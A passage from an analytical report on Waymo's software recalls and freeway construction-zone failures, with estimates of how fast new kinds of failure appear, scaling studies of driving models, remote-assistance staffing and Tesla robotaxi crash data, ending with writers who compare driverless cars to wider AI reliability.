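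But the limit concerns faults that nobody has found yet. The faults behind the spring incursions had already caused failures, and Waymo believed its engineers had corrected them. Cars still drove into closures after the April measures, the June software and the restriction of 6 November. Counting every car, there were 24 recorded incursions before Waymo had a working fix, more than the estimated average of 11 failures per fault for the school buses. Some of the 24 happened within hours of each other, before anybody could have written a correction, so engineers tried and failed fewer than 24 times.

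The failures may have had different causes. The Phoenix cars missed signs at ramps, the Bay Area cars moved between cones, and the "unusual circumstances" of the autumn may be something else. If so, each fix may have worked on the fault it was meant for, but a single familiar situation contained several faults, which engineers found one at a time by letting driverless cars make the mistakes in traffic. This is close to what Koopman describes, except that the faults lie inside a common situation and not among thousands of rare ones.

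The restriction of 6 November is the clearest failure, whatever the causes were. It was meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closures, which doesn't require correcting the software's judgement, yet three cars entered closed lanes within three days. Waymo evidently didn't know where all the closures were. Infobae points out that sudden changes to a road can leave a car's detailed map out of date, so the car has to rely on recognising displaced cones, temporary barriers and workers' signals.

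The best explanation for the record up to November is that freeways introduced new faults and Waymo's fixes did not remove them. A later fix that worked would still be compatible with the view that failures fall steadily, as the drop in school bus citations after March may be. But that fix would come at least a year after launch and after two software recalls for the same issue.

### Whether the ban was an overreaction

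Waymo called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents". The DMV acted five days after the traffic break on Interstate 280, a video of which drew more than 3.3 million views. The timing suggests publicity may have hurried the decision. Waymo had voluntarily stopped freeway driving in May, when seven cars entered construction zones in one day.

Eleven incursions without a collision are poor evidence that incursions are harmless. By the same calculation as for the school buses, the chance of a collision could be as high as 24% per incursion. A collision could also be severe, since a car at 65 mph has nearly seven times the energy it has at 25 mph, and people may be working on foot behind the cones. Infobae reports that road workers' unions have warned about driverless cars near their crews, where eye contact with a driver often prevents accidents.

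The strongest argument against the ban is that some passengers will take longer Waymo rides on surface streets, and others will switch to human drivers, who may be more dangerous on the freeway than Waymo's cars. Without a published freeway crash rate, neither the DMV nor its critics can show whether the ban prevents more injuries than it causes.

The DMV complained that incursions kept happening after corrective action, and Waymo's filings support this. Waymo may have stopped freeway driving in other states partly to avoid similar orders there, but it would have had less reason to stop everywhere if it had been confident the problem was limited to a few incidents on two Bay Area freeways.

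## Whether new kinds of failure are arriving more slowly

Waymo has filed eight recalls over its driving software since February 2024, two of them concerning closed freeway lanes. The other six each describe a different fault, so the list is a rough count of the kinds of failure found so far. If failures shrink steadily, each new fault should take more miles to appear and involve a more obscure situation.

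### The eight recalls

The three oldest recalls involve cars hitting things on ordinary streets. In December 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). The software had misjudged where the pickup would go. The tow truck kept driving, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup.

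In May 2024 an empty driverless car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a crash. Two of them were that the software rated the pole as unlikely to cause much damage and that the map lacked a hard road edge beside it.

Waymo's cars also hit chains, gates and similar barriers 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). Press reports often mention only the seven collisions that NHTSA asked about. None of the collisions behind these three recalls injured anyone.

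| Filed | Fault | Cars | Million driverless miles by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 February 2024 | Misjudging a towed pickup truck | 444 | 10 |
| 10 June 2024 | Hitting a utility pole | 672 | 20 |
| 12 May 2025 | Hitting gates and chains | 1,212 | 83 |
| 10 December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | 161 |
| 30 April 2026 | Driving into floods on fast roads | 3,791 | 237 |
| 12 June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 261 |
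| 19 November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 350 |
| 19 November 2026 | Driving on when an officer is hidden | 4,488 | 350 |

Parks, in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, also counts the June 2026 recall as Waymo's sixth. The table leaves out JLR's *High Voltage (HV) Battery Pack Assembly Thermal Overload* (2026), the carmaker's recall covering the batteries in Waymo's Jaguars, because it doesn't concern driving. Where a notice has several versions, the table gives the earliest date on record. For example, the Los Angeles Times dates the flood recall to 30 April, but the version in NHTSA's file is from 6 May.

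The mileages are estimates, because Waymo publishes totals only every few months. For the school bus recall, the total was 127.2 million at the end of September 2025 and 170.7 million at the end of December. The filing came 71 days into that 92-day quarter, so the estimate is

127.2 + 43.5 × 71/92 ≈ 161 million

The November 2026 figure assumes that the cars kept driving 3.9 million miles a week after June.

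### Recalls per mile and per year

Waymo had driven 22.2 million driverless miles by the end of June 2024, according to The Verge Today, and had filed two recalls. It filed four more over the next 249 million miles. The rate fell from 9 recalls per 100 million miles to 1.6, which looks like good support for the view that failure rates fall steadily.

However, the 22-million-mile mark comes just under three weeks after the pole recall, so this choice of cut-off makes the early rate look especially high. Even so, if recalls had arrived at a constant rate per mile, two or more of the eight would have fallen within the first 22 million miles about 8% of the time. Calendar years give a less dramatic picture:

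| Period | Million miles | Recalls | Per 100 million miles | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2023 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 41 | 2 | 4.9 | 2 |
| 2025 | 121 | 2 | 1.7 | 2 |
| January–November 2026 | 186 | 4 | 2.2 | 4.4 |

Waymo's recalls per mile fell by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025 and then rose slightly in 2026. The number of recalls per year stayed the same in 2025 and then doubled in 2026. The two measures differ because Waymo's cars drove about five times as many miles a year in 2026 as in 2024. Over the same period, the recall rate per mile fell by a little over half.

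The rate of new faults per mile is more useful to someone deciding whether to ride in a Waymo car, because it reflects how likely a given trip is to run into a fault nobody has found. Theories of reliability growth also concern this rate. The rate per year matters more to regulators, fire departments and Waymo's engineers, who have to deal with each new fault however many miles the cars drive. If about four faults appear each year and each takes six months to fix, as the hand-signal fault did, about two will be waiting for a fix at any time.

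The 2026 mileage is probably a little too low because Waymo's totals cover five metropolitan areas, while the recall count includes faults from anywhere, such as the one involving the flood in San Antonio. Increasing the mileage by 10% would lower the 2026 rate from 2.2 to 2.0 recalls per 100 million miles.

### New faults and failed fixes

The November recall over closed freeway lanes involved much the same situation as the June one, so it is better counted as a failed fix than as a new kind of failure. That leaves seven kinds, three of them from 2026. On this count, new kinds arrived at 1.6 per 100 million miles in 2026, about the same as 1.7 in 2025, so all of the improvement per mile came between 2024 and 2025.

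The count of seven depends on how failures are grouped. The gate recall covers both failures to detect a barrier properly and wrong responses to barriers the software had detected, and the freeway incursions may also have had several causes. Counting each cause separately would give perhaps a dozen. Treating cones, stop arms and hand signals as one problem (failing to obey a temporary instruction) would give fewer than seven.

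The list also goes against the prediction that faults should become more obscure. The oldest recall describes a pickup truck being towed backwards at an angle by a tow truck that was driving straight in a turning lane. The recent ones describe school buses, construction zones and police officers, which any driver encounters. The steady-fall view can explain part of this, because freeways were new to the service in November 2025, but it explains the recalls involving school buses and police officers less well.

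### Fitting a discovery curve

In the model of a thinning tail, the number of kinds of failure found grows as T^b, where T is the miles driven and b is 1/s, and a larger s means that rare situations run out sooner. For Crow's version of the power law, the standard estimate from n faults found at mileages t₁ to tₙ is

b = n / [ln(T/t₁) + ln(T/t₂) + … + ln(T/tₙ)]

By the end of November 2026, T was about 356 million miles. The seven kinds of failure give logarithms of 3.57, 2.88, 1.46, 0.79, 0.41, 0.31 and 0.02, which add up to 9.44. So b is 7/9.44, or about 0.74, and s is about 1.35. At those values, driving ten times as many miles would cut the rate at which new kinds of failure appear by a factor of only 1.8.

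The 95% interval for b runs from 0.3 to 1.4. The low end corresponds to an s of about 3.4, which is more favourable than most optimists assume. Values of b above 1 mean that new kinds of failure are arriving faster per mile than before. The next table shows that the data can barely distinguish a tail with an s of 2 from one with an s of 1.1 when both curves are scaled to reach seven kinds by November 2026.

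| By the end of | Million miles | Kinds found | Expected if s = 2 | Expected if s = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 2024 | 50 | 2 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 2025 | 171 | 4 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| November 2026 | 356 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The two curves never differ by more than about one and a half recalls. Estimating b to within 0.2 would require nearly 50 kinds of failure, and reaching that number would take at least ten more years of recalls at the 2026 pace.

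The estimate also depends heavily on how we date each fault. A recall can be filed long after the first failure. For example, the first known gate collision happened 29 months before the recall. If we date faults by their first known failure instead, and assume the fleet had driven about a million miles by that gate collision, b drops to 0.47 and s rises to 2.1, which favours the steady-fall view. But this method leaves out recent failures that may still lead to a recall. Adding two failures without their own recalls, the San Francisco power cut and the car that tried to pass a police traffic break, brings b back up to about 0.58.

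Counting the kinds that have come up only once, as the Good-Turing method does, gives another rough estimate of s, because they should make up about 1/s of all kinds. The public record contains nearly 80 incidents of the seven kinds, and three kinds came up once: the towed truck (counted as one encounter), the pole and the hidden officer. That gives an s of about 2.3 and a chance of about 4% that the next incident will be of a new kind. The true chance is probably higher, because one-off failures are the least likely to lead to a recall.

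None of these fits allows for changes in where the cars drive. In October 2026 alone, Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, and added nearly 250 square miles across five areas, including San Diego. The flood and freeway recalls both followed this kind of expansion. The other five kinds of failure arose on the sort of city streets Waymo had driven for years. Three of them led to a recall in the first 83 million miles and two in the 273 million since, a drop from 3.6 to 0.7 per 100 million miles.

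This split fits the idea that new kinds of failure gradually become rarer in familiar conditions, while each expansion brings more of them. But the evidence is weak, because a constant rate would produce a split that uneven about one time in twelve, and because it is easy to find a pattern when sorting seven cases after the fact.

### What turns a fault into a recall

The law requires a manufacturer to notify NHTSA once it decides in good faith that a defect affects safety, even if it has already fixed the defect, as NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains. Companies, including Waymo, often call these recalls voluntary. The company makes the initial decision, but it may do so while NHTSA is asking questions.

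Whether a kind of failure appears on the list of recalls may depend partly on NHTSA's involvement. Waymo regarded the towed-truck situation as exceptionally rare and the collisions as minor, and it had started updating the software by 20 December 2023. It discussed the case with NHTSA five times before its Safety Board decided to file a recall. The gate recall came a day short of a year after NHTSA opened an investigation, and more than four months after the fix had reached every car. Waymo said it had been working on the problem before NHTSA asked. If so, there might have been no recall without the investigation, and this kind of failure would be missing from the list.

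The school bus recall also followed a federal investigation, and AutoSpies links the timing of the hand-signal recall to talks between Waymo and NHTSA. So regulatory attention influenced at least four of the eight recalls. Regulators have paid more attention as the fleet has grown, which could make recalls more frequent even if the software has not produced more new faults.

The threshold for filing a recall also seems to have changed. The first three recalls all followed collisions, 19 in total, but of the five since, only the hand-signal recall did. This is probably partly because Waymo's software now rarely causes its cars to hit things, so the remaining faults are about when to stop and when to go. Waymo and NHTSA also probably now treat as defects some behaviour that would not have led to a recall in 2024. If the threshold has dropped, the 2024 count is too low by today's standards,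 and new kinds of failure have become rarer per mile faster than the recalls suggest.

The number of failures behind a recall varies too much for recalls to be a consistent unit. One collision with a pole led to a recall in 20 days, whereas the recall for chains and gates came after 16 collisions and 29 months. A single recall can also cover several faults, as the gate recall did, so counting recalls undercounts the kinds of failure.

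Other failures are missing from the list of recalls. The Verge Today reports that a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, and none of the eight recalls covers this. Waymo may also have found it easier to fix faults quietly when it had a few hundred cars than it does now, with thousands of cars and people filming them. If so, that is another reason the early count is too low.

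Most of these biases make the early years look better relative to 2026 than they were. The fall in the rate per mile is therefore more likely to be real than it would seem from the small numbers alone, though its size can't be determined. The rise in recalls per year is harder to interpret, because closer scrutiny could explain some or all of it.

### Better counts than recalls

NHTSA's investigations are an alternative to recalls for counting new kinds of failure. The agency opened one into Waymo's driving in May 2024, after reports that included collisions with gates and chains, and another over school buses in October 2025. In 2026 it opened an investigation into the crash with a child in Santa Monica and a query into whether the school bus fix had worked. Not counting the query, which repeats an earlier subject, there was one new subject a year while annual mileage grew about fivefold,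 a much better trend than the one in recalls.

But NHTSA opens an investigation only when a problem is visible or serious enough, and it never opened one for the pole. A single investigation can also cover several faults. Three cases are too few to show a trend, and the total depends partly on how many investigators the agency has.

Police notices should eventually be more useful. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The notices can cover failures in which nothing gets hit, and an officer, not the company, decides whether to record them. But they will depend on where police are, and they will sort failures by the law broken. A car that ran a red light because its sensors missed the signal would look the same as one that ran it because it misread a police officer's wave. A few months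 of notices also can't show a trend.

Researchers could instead classify the narratives in the federal crash file, but they would need open-ended categories. Waymo sorts its crashes into 11 types, such as collisions at intersections or with cyclists, so it would put a new kind of failure under an existing type. The towed truck would probably count as an ordinary collision between two vehicles. Even with open-ended categories, the file would miss most failures involving school buses, floods and closed lanes, because the cars usually hit nothing.

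Waymo probably has the best record of new kinds of failure. Its recall notices describe a Field Safety Committee that reviews incidents and decides on fixes or restrictions, and a Safety Board that then decides whether to file a recall. The committee's cases must include faults that never became recalls. If an independent reviewer sorted those cases by cause, and Waymo published the number of new causes, the number of causes seen only once, and the miles driven on each type of road every quarter, outsiders could estimate how quickly new causes are being found in old and new conditions separately.

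## Better driving models, tighter limits and human help

Waymo's failures per mile have fallen on several measures, but that alone doesn't show that the cars drive better. Better driving models can lower the rate, and so can more detailed maps and rules, limits on where and when the cars drive, and help from remote staff.

Suppose a fleet drives in several kinds of conditions. For each one, let w be its share of the miles, f the number of failures per million miles the software would have there on its own, and h the share of those failures that remote staff prevent. The fleet's failure rate is the sum, over all conditions, of

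w × f × (1 − h)

Better models, maps and rules reduce f. Limits reduce w in the worst conditions, and more remote help increases h. Suppose a fleet drives 1% of its miles in heavy rain, where it has 20 failures per million miles, and the rest in easier weather, where it has 0.5.

| Change | Failures per million miles |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| A better model halves the failures in heavy rain | 0.60 |
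| Remote staff prevent half the failures in heavy rain | 0.60 |
| The cars stop driving in heavy rain | 0.50 |

An outsider who sees only the total number of failures can't tell how much of a drop came from a better driving model and how much from remote human help. Keeping the cars off the road in the rain reduces failures more than either.

### Scaling laws for driving

A language model's error falls predictably as developers increase its size, training data and training computation, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested whether this pattern also holds for the kind of driving model Waymo uses, which predicts how nearby road users will move and plans the car's path.

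The study used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles, and left out all automated driving. Its 84 models, with between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters, were trained to predict the next 11 seconds of movement from the previous five. The largest computing budget was a little over a hundred times the smallest, compared with about ten million times for language models.

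The prediction error fell with computing power C roughly as

L(C) = aC^b + L∞

where b is negative and L∞ is a floor that extra computing power doesn't remove. The curve fits much better with the floor than without it. Part of the floor may be the unpredictability of other road users, which no model can learn away. Baniodeh and colleagues think it more likely reflects their limited data, overlapping training examples and the basic description of the scene that they gave the models.

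The best model size grew as C^0.63 and the best number of training examples as C^0.44, where C is computing power. With ten times the computing power, a developer should train a model about 4.3 times larger on about 2.8 times as many examples. These exponents describe how to divide a computing budget and don't measure how quickly failures fall. For the same budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed far more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest this may be because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs a lot of it to learn the less common kinds. That fits Liu and Feng's argument about rarity.

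Baniodeh and colleagues tested whether lower prediction error meant better driving by letting the models drive a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time among simulated and replayed traffic. The number of failed runs fell as computing power grew, again towards a floor. This is the best published evidence that larger models drive better. Such a test was needed because earlier studies had often found that prediction accuracy was a poor guide to driving.

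But the simulation differs from the road in ways that matter for rare failures:

- A run failed if the car collided, but also if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Fewer failures might mean fewer collisions or just a more human pace.
- The models received the positions, speeds and sizes of road users, the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights. Nothing in those inputs would represent a police officer's hand signal or a school bus's stop arm.
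- The researchers chose the test scenes for variety from driving that Waymo had already recorded, so the test can't measure how a model copes with a situation the fleet has never met.

Baniodeh and colleagues report no road results, and they caution that they tested too narrow a range of computing power to establish a law for driving performance. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) reports a separate experiment on Waymo's public dataset in which larger models also predicted movement significantly better when they had enough data. This supports the finding about prediction but provides no evidence about driving on the road.

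In one of Waymo's smaller experiments, Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on the movements of other road users, then tested how well they predicted the Waymo car's path. Ten miles of this data was as useful as two to three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's own drivers. A fleet could therefore learn some local habits in a new city by watching residents drive, though Waymo's cars had recorded all the other drivers in this experiment.

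### Simulated rare events

The large model behind Waymo's driving software also underlies its simulator. In February, Waymo (2026) announced a new simulator called the Waymo World Model. It is built on Genie 3, a general-purpose Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes. Because Genie 3 was trained on a huge and varied set of videos, engineers can use it to create situations the fleet has never recorded, including a tornado, an elephant and a lorry facing the wrong way. They can describe a scene in words, rearrange its road users or convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation. The simulator produces both camera images and lidar data (distances measured with laser pulses).

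A simulator that generates a wide range of scenes may still model the car's sensors and the traffic inaccurately. For example, a simulated tornado may look convincing on video but produce the wrong lidar data.

The announcement includes no road results. One demonstration shows a flooded residential street with furniture floating in it. Two months later, a Waymo car drove into flood water on a 40 mph road in San Antonio. The incident is only weak evidence against the simulator, because the demonstrated scene may not have been used in training, and a flooded cul-de-sac is a different problem from a flooded fast road. It does show that being able to simulate a hazard doesn't ensure that the cars handle it.

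Snow would be a better test. Waymo has simulated snow on the Golden Gate Bridge and in a tropical city, but its driverless cars have had almost no practice in real snow. If simulation can replace experience, the cars' first million driverless miles in a snowy city should produce fewer new kinds of failure than the move onto freeways did.

### Maps and rules

Before Waymo's cars drive in a new area, its staff study the local traffic laws and driving habits, build the legal requirements into the system and update the software, according to the company's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with California's utilities commission. Waymo also calls its technology "highly transferable to new environments" in the filing.

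Maps and rules can make a car much safer on the streets they cover, but not necessarily on others. The 2024 crash with a utility pole happened partly because the map lacked a hard road edge. Adding the edge would prevent a repeat in that one alley, whereas better recognition of poles would help everywhere, though either change would lower the crash rate in Phoenix.

Waymo doesn't publish how much work each new city takes. A fall in the number of local changes per city would support its claim that local peculiarities are "becoming fewer with every city". If each city needed as many changes as the last, a low crash rate in a new city would be due more to preparation than to general driving ability.

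### Limits on where the cars drive

The California DMV issued Waymo's deployment permit in September 2021, and Waymo received approval to charge for driverless rides in August 2023. By March 2025 the permit covered every type of road, every speed limit, all hours and all rain and fog, and excluded only widespread snow or ice on the road. The November 2025 expansion added territory, including Sacramento and San Diego, but left those conditions unchanged.

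The permit doesn't reliably show where the cars drive. It covered freeways for at least eight months before Waymo sold freeway rides to the public. It also lets Waymo restrict its cars by area, time of day, type of road or weather at any time. Waymo did so in 2026 when it paused service during floods and took its cars off freeways, before the DMV barred them from California freeways.

Pausing service lowers the measured rate of the failures it is meant to avoid. If a tenth of Waymo's miles were on freeways, its cars entered closed freeway lanes about 0.14 times per million miles on all roads between November 2025 and May 2026. With no driverless freeway trips, that rate is zero, even if the software is as likely to enter a closed lane as before. But pausing freeway service could raise the fleet's crash rate without making any street more dangerous, because freeways usually have fewer crashes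 per mile than city streets.

A pause also slows learning, because the limit on the failure rate in Bishop and Bloomfield's formula falls only as miles accumulate in the conditions where the faults appear. While the driverless cars stay off freeways, Waymo can still learn from simulation and from tests with safety drivers. But some faults that only a driverless car can reveal will remain when service resumes.

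Operating limits do protect passengers, as when a taxi company suspends service in a flood. A car that recognises a flood and turns back also has a real skill. Waymo says its cars can do some of this themselves, slowing down in dense fog and heavy rain and finding a safe place to stop if they encounter conditions outside their limits. But when staff set the limits from a weather forecast, the lower failure rate is evidence about their decisions and the forecast rather than the software's skill.

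### How often the cars ask for help

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how often remote staff help their vehicles. All seven refused to say, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by his office. The driverless truck company Aurora replied only that the frequency "varies" (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo withheld its figure as a trade secret, but said that the number of requests per mile had "materially reduced" over time because of improvements to the driving system.

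Waymo did publish its staffing. In February, Waymo (2026) had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which drove over four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides a week. That is about 43 cars per agent. It also sets a limit on how much help the cars can be getting:

70 agents × 168 hours = 11,760 hours a week

or less than two minutes per ride, even if every agent were busy every second. At 12.5 mph, the average speed in Waymo's scaling study, four million miles take 320,000 hours. Agents could therefore attend to the cars for at most about 4% of their driving time.

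This rules out the idea that people in an office are secretly driving the cars, but it only loosely limits how often the cars request help. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 agents could answer one for every three miles the fleet drives. The true rate could be a hundred times lower with the same staffing if Waymo kept spare agents for emergencies.

Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, told Markey that the agents' tasks range from checking whether a car is empty or dirty to suggesting a path around an obstacle. A car requests help when it detects an ambiguous situation, even if it could proceed confidently, and keeps driving while it waits. It resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before an agent answers, and it can reject the agent's advice. About half the agents work in the Philippines, which Waymo's chief safety officer disclosed at a Senate hearing that month. Specialists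 in the United States handle collisions and other emergencies. They also have a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, which Waymo said it had never used outside training.

Remote help probably has little effect on Waymo's crash rate. Agents take seconds to answer, which is too slow to prevent most collisions, and Waymo says that isn't their job. Remote help probably has more effect on failures in which nothing gets hit, such as when a car stops in the street or can't find its way around a closure. Regulators have paid the most attention to these failures. Remote help can also cause failures, as when an agent's wrong answer sent a car past a school bus in Austin. Markey's report cites that case as a reason to doubt that the cars ignore dangerous advice.

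The decline in requests per mile may be real progress, but Waymo could also have lowered the number by making the cars request help less readily. For example, the rate falls if a car drives past a police officer without requesting help.

### Tesla's robotaxis

Waymo's cars combine cameras with lidar, radar and detailed maps. Tesla relies on cameras and a single neural network that learns the whole driving task, so its record should be a good test of whether better models alone make failures rarer. However, Tesla publishes too little data for that test.

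Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car who could stop it. The table shows running totals that the press calculated from federal crash reports and Tesla's mileage.

| Count | Miles | Crashes | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| First months of service | about 250,000 | 4 | 62,500 |
| July to November 2025 | about 500,000 | 9 | 55,600 |
| To mid-January 2026 | about 800,000 | 14 | 57,100 |

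The early counts come from TechSpot and the last from Fortune (2026). The crash rate barely moved, but 14 crashes are consistent with anything from one every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000. The mileage is also uncertain, since Fortune puts the total through November at about 700,000, not 500,000. If so, the cars averaged one crash per 78,000 miles over the first nine crashes and one per 20,000 over the next five, which would mean they were getting much worse.

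Fortune overstated the gap when it calculated that the cars crashed eight times as often as human drivers, who have one crash about every 500,000 miles. The human figure includes only crashes reported to the police, while Tesla has to report many lesser ones. Teoh and colleagues reviewed Level 4 crashes and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22% of them to the police. At that rate, Tesla would have had about three such crashes in Austin, compared with an expected 1.6 for human drivers. But the threshold for mandatory reports rose just before the service opened, so Tesla's share is probably higher.

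Tesla began carrying passengers with no employee in the car in 2026. It reported "zero notable incidents" over 380,000 such miles in July, according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Fox Business). Its head of AI software said that any reported incidents involved others hitting stationary Teslas. The federal reports for mid-June to mid-July support this. They list two incidents, both caused by human drivers who hit a stopped or parked Tesla, according to *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026).

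That is a good month, and possibly a real improvement on 2025, but 380,000 miles is a short distance. A fleet with the same injury crash rate as human drivers in Waymo's cities would have no injury crashes over that distance about a quarter of the time. Electrek reported that Tesla claimed a million unsupervised miles by September, while Waymo had driven 271 million by June.

Tesla's totals also mix different kinds of service. Its paid rides had covered about 2.4 million miles by the end of June, most of them with an employee aboard. In the San Francisco Bay Area, the cars still had a safety driver, as Juurikas (2026) reported in *Tesla Robotaxi passes 2.4 million paid miles*. Dividing all the crashes by all the miles would therefore not give the crash rate of any one system.

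### Tesla's supervised miles

Tesla has far more data from private owners using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its Level 2 driver-assistance software, which they must supervise. Tesla claims one major collision every 5.3 million miles with the software, compared with one every 660,000 miles for the average American driver, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Customers Drive Over 8B Miles With FSD* (2026).

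Researchers dispute the comparison because the two figures count crashes differently and because owners use the software more on highways, Particle News reports. The highway effect could be large. Suppose human drivers crash three times as often per mile on other roads as on highways, and drive 30% of their miles on highways. If 80% of the miles driven with Tesla's software are on highways, human drivers with the same mix of roads would have one major collision every 1.1 million miles. Tesla's advantage would shrink from a factor of eight to less than five.

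The figure also measures the software and an attentive human together. If the software steers towards a wall and the owner brakes in time, the count includes no collision. Former Tesla workers who labelled videos from these cars said they had seen the cars hit a concrete wall and fail to avoid a construction zone or pull over for emergency vehicles, according to a June 2026 letter to NHTSA from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). These accounts don't include mileage, and the workers may have seen an unusually bad selection of videos. But Waymo's cars, which have different sensors and a different design, also had trouble with construction zones and emergency vehicles on freeways.

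A single average can't show whether Tesla's newer driving models are better than its older ones. Comparing them would require each software version's collision rate on the same types of road, and the number of times owners took over.

Tesla's experience nonetheless suggests that miles alone don't make a system reliable. Its customers had driven over eight billion miles with the software by February 2026. If each of 1,000 faults had disappeared after its first failure, Bishop and Bloomfield's limit on the failure rate would be about one every 22 million miles, and Tesla would hardly have needed an employee in its robotaxis. But owners who take over early hide many failures, and Tesla has to notice and fix each remaining one, so eight billion supervised miles do much less to make the software reliable than the same number of driverless miles.

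### The Cybercab investigation

Tesla launched the Cybercab, a taxi without a steering wheel, in Austin on 3 September 2026. Federal regulators opened an investigation a day later (Condon, 2026, *Federal regulators are investigating Musk’s new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch*).

The investigation is about certification, not crashes. American carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, some of which assume a human driver. NHTSA wants to know how Tesla certified a car without the usual controls, and whether the company decided that some of the standards didn't apply. The outcome could determine whether the Cybercab stays on the road, but it will reveal little about how well the car drives.

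### Why Tesla and Waymo are hard to compare

Tesla redacts most of the detail in its federal crash reports, so outsiders often can't tell who hit whom. Waymo doesn't redact its narratives, and it publishes its driverless mileage by city every few months, while Tesla's mileage figures come mostly from investor presentations.

The companies also differ in what their remote staff may do. Tesla told Markey that its staff can drive a car remotely as a last resort, taking over at no more than 2 mph and reaching at most 10 mph. A remote worker might therefore drive a stuck Tesla out, while a stuck Waymo would have to find its own way out with advice or wait for someone to collect it.

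Even with perfect data, comparing the companies wouldn't show whether lidar, maps, a different model or a more cautious choice of streets caused the difference in their results, because the companies differ in all of these at once.

### Looking for the effect of a better model

The clearest evidence that better models make rare failures rarer would be a drop in one company's failure rate after it introduced a larger model, with roads, weather and remote help unchanged. The crash and disengagement figures from Waymo, Cruise and Tesla don't clearly show such a drop.

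Cruise has the closest to a like-for-like comparison over a long period, because it tested in San Francisco throughout. It went 79 times as far between disengagements in 2022 as in 2017, but it decided which disengagements to report, and its figures don't identify which software was running. Waymo's injury crashes per mile fell by 18% after September 2025, but most of that drop seems to reflect easier roads. The freeway problem also affects Waymo's newest hardware and software, the sixth generation, which its second freeway recall covers.

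Waymo's handling of school buses is the best example of software improving under fixed conditions. The company says it has had no citations for passing them since March 2026, even though its cars were driving more miles than before. It hasn't said what changed, and the improvement may come more from a specific rule than from a larger model.

A visible effect on crashes would be hard to produce even with a much better model. Suppose Waymo ran its old and new software side by side on the same streets. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 95% confidence level, each version would need to drive about

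7.84 × (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ − λ₂)²

million miles, where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two crash rates per million miles. If the new model halved an injury crash rate of 0.6, each version would need 78 million miles, or about nine months of driving by the whole fleet at four million miles a week. If it cut the rate by a fifth, the test would take more than five years. Waymo would have replaced both versions long before then.

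Waymo could get an answer much sooner from requests for remote assistance because they are more common. If the cars asked for help once every 50 miles, a 10% reduction would show up after about 75,000 miles with each version, which the fleet drives in a few hours. The test would need to run longer to cover different weather and to check that the new software still asked for help when it should. Waymo already logs every request, so it could publish the rate for each software version and type of road without revealing how the software works.

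## What the driving record says about other AI systems

Several writers treat driverless cars as a preview of what will happen when AI systems do other work unsupervised. Their reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. An AI system that performs very well still meets situations nobody prepared it for.
2. Those situations cluster where the system has not worked before.
3. An AI system that acts on a large scale in unfamiliar conditions will therefore meet many of them.

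Waymo's record supports the first premise well. Its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, yet they have passed stopped school buses, driven into a flood and entered closed freeway lanes. The evidence for clustering is weaker, because only two of the seven kinds of failure behind Waymo's recalls followed an expansion. Even if the conclusion is right, it does not establish how much harm surprising failures do, and most of Waymo's recent ones hurt nobody.

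### Writers who reason from cars to AI

Cummings makes the most direct comparison in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023). She argues that driving software and language models both make statistical guesses from their training data and struggle when the world doesn't match it. One of her examples is a Cruise car that ran into the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. The software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and it rejected lidar data that had located the bus correctly. She warns that a fleet could make a similar mistake after moving to a city with different buses, and expects language models to have similar trouble. A 2023 commentary in Communications of the ACM made the same comparison and included the criticism that a passenger's safety still depended too much on "the vagaries of data".

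In *As AI enteres the real world*, the journalist Bob Sullivan (2026) applies the argument to Waymo's June recall. He calls it a ridiculous engineering failure to release cars that can't cope with something as common as road construction, and predicts that AI in general will plateau as it moves into the real world. Waymo's failed freeway fixes give his view some support, though the company reports no recent citations over school buses.

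In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use driving to argue that AI will change the economy slowly. They compare driverless cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improve in a loop, where better software produces better data, which improves the software. AlphaZero needed only a few hours, while driving took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round could be scaled up from the last. They call the difference between what a system can do and what it can do reliably the "capability-reliability gap", and see it as a major obstacle for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

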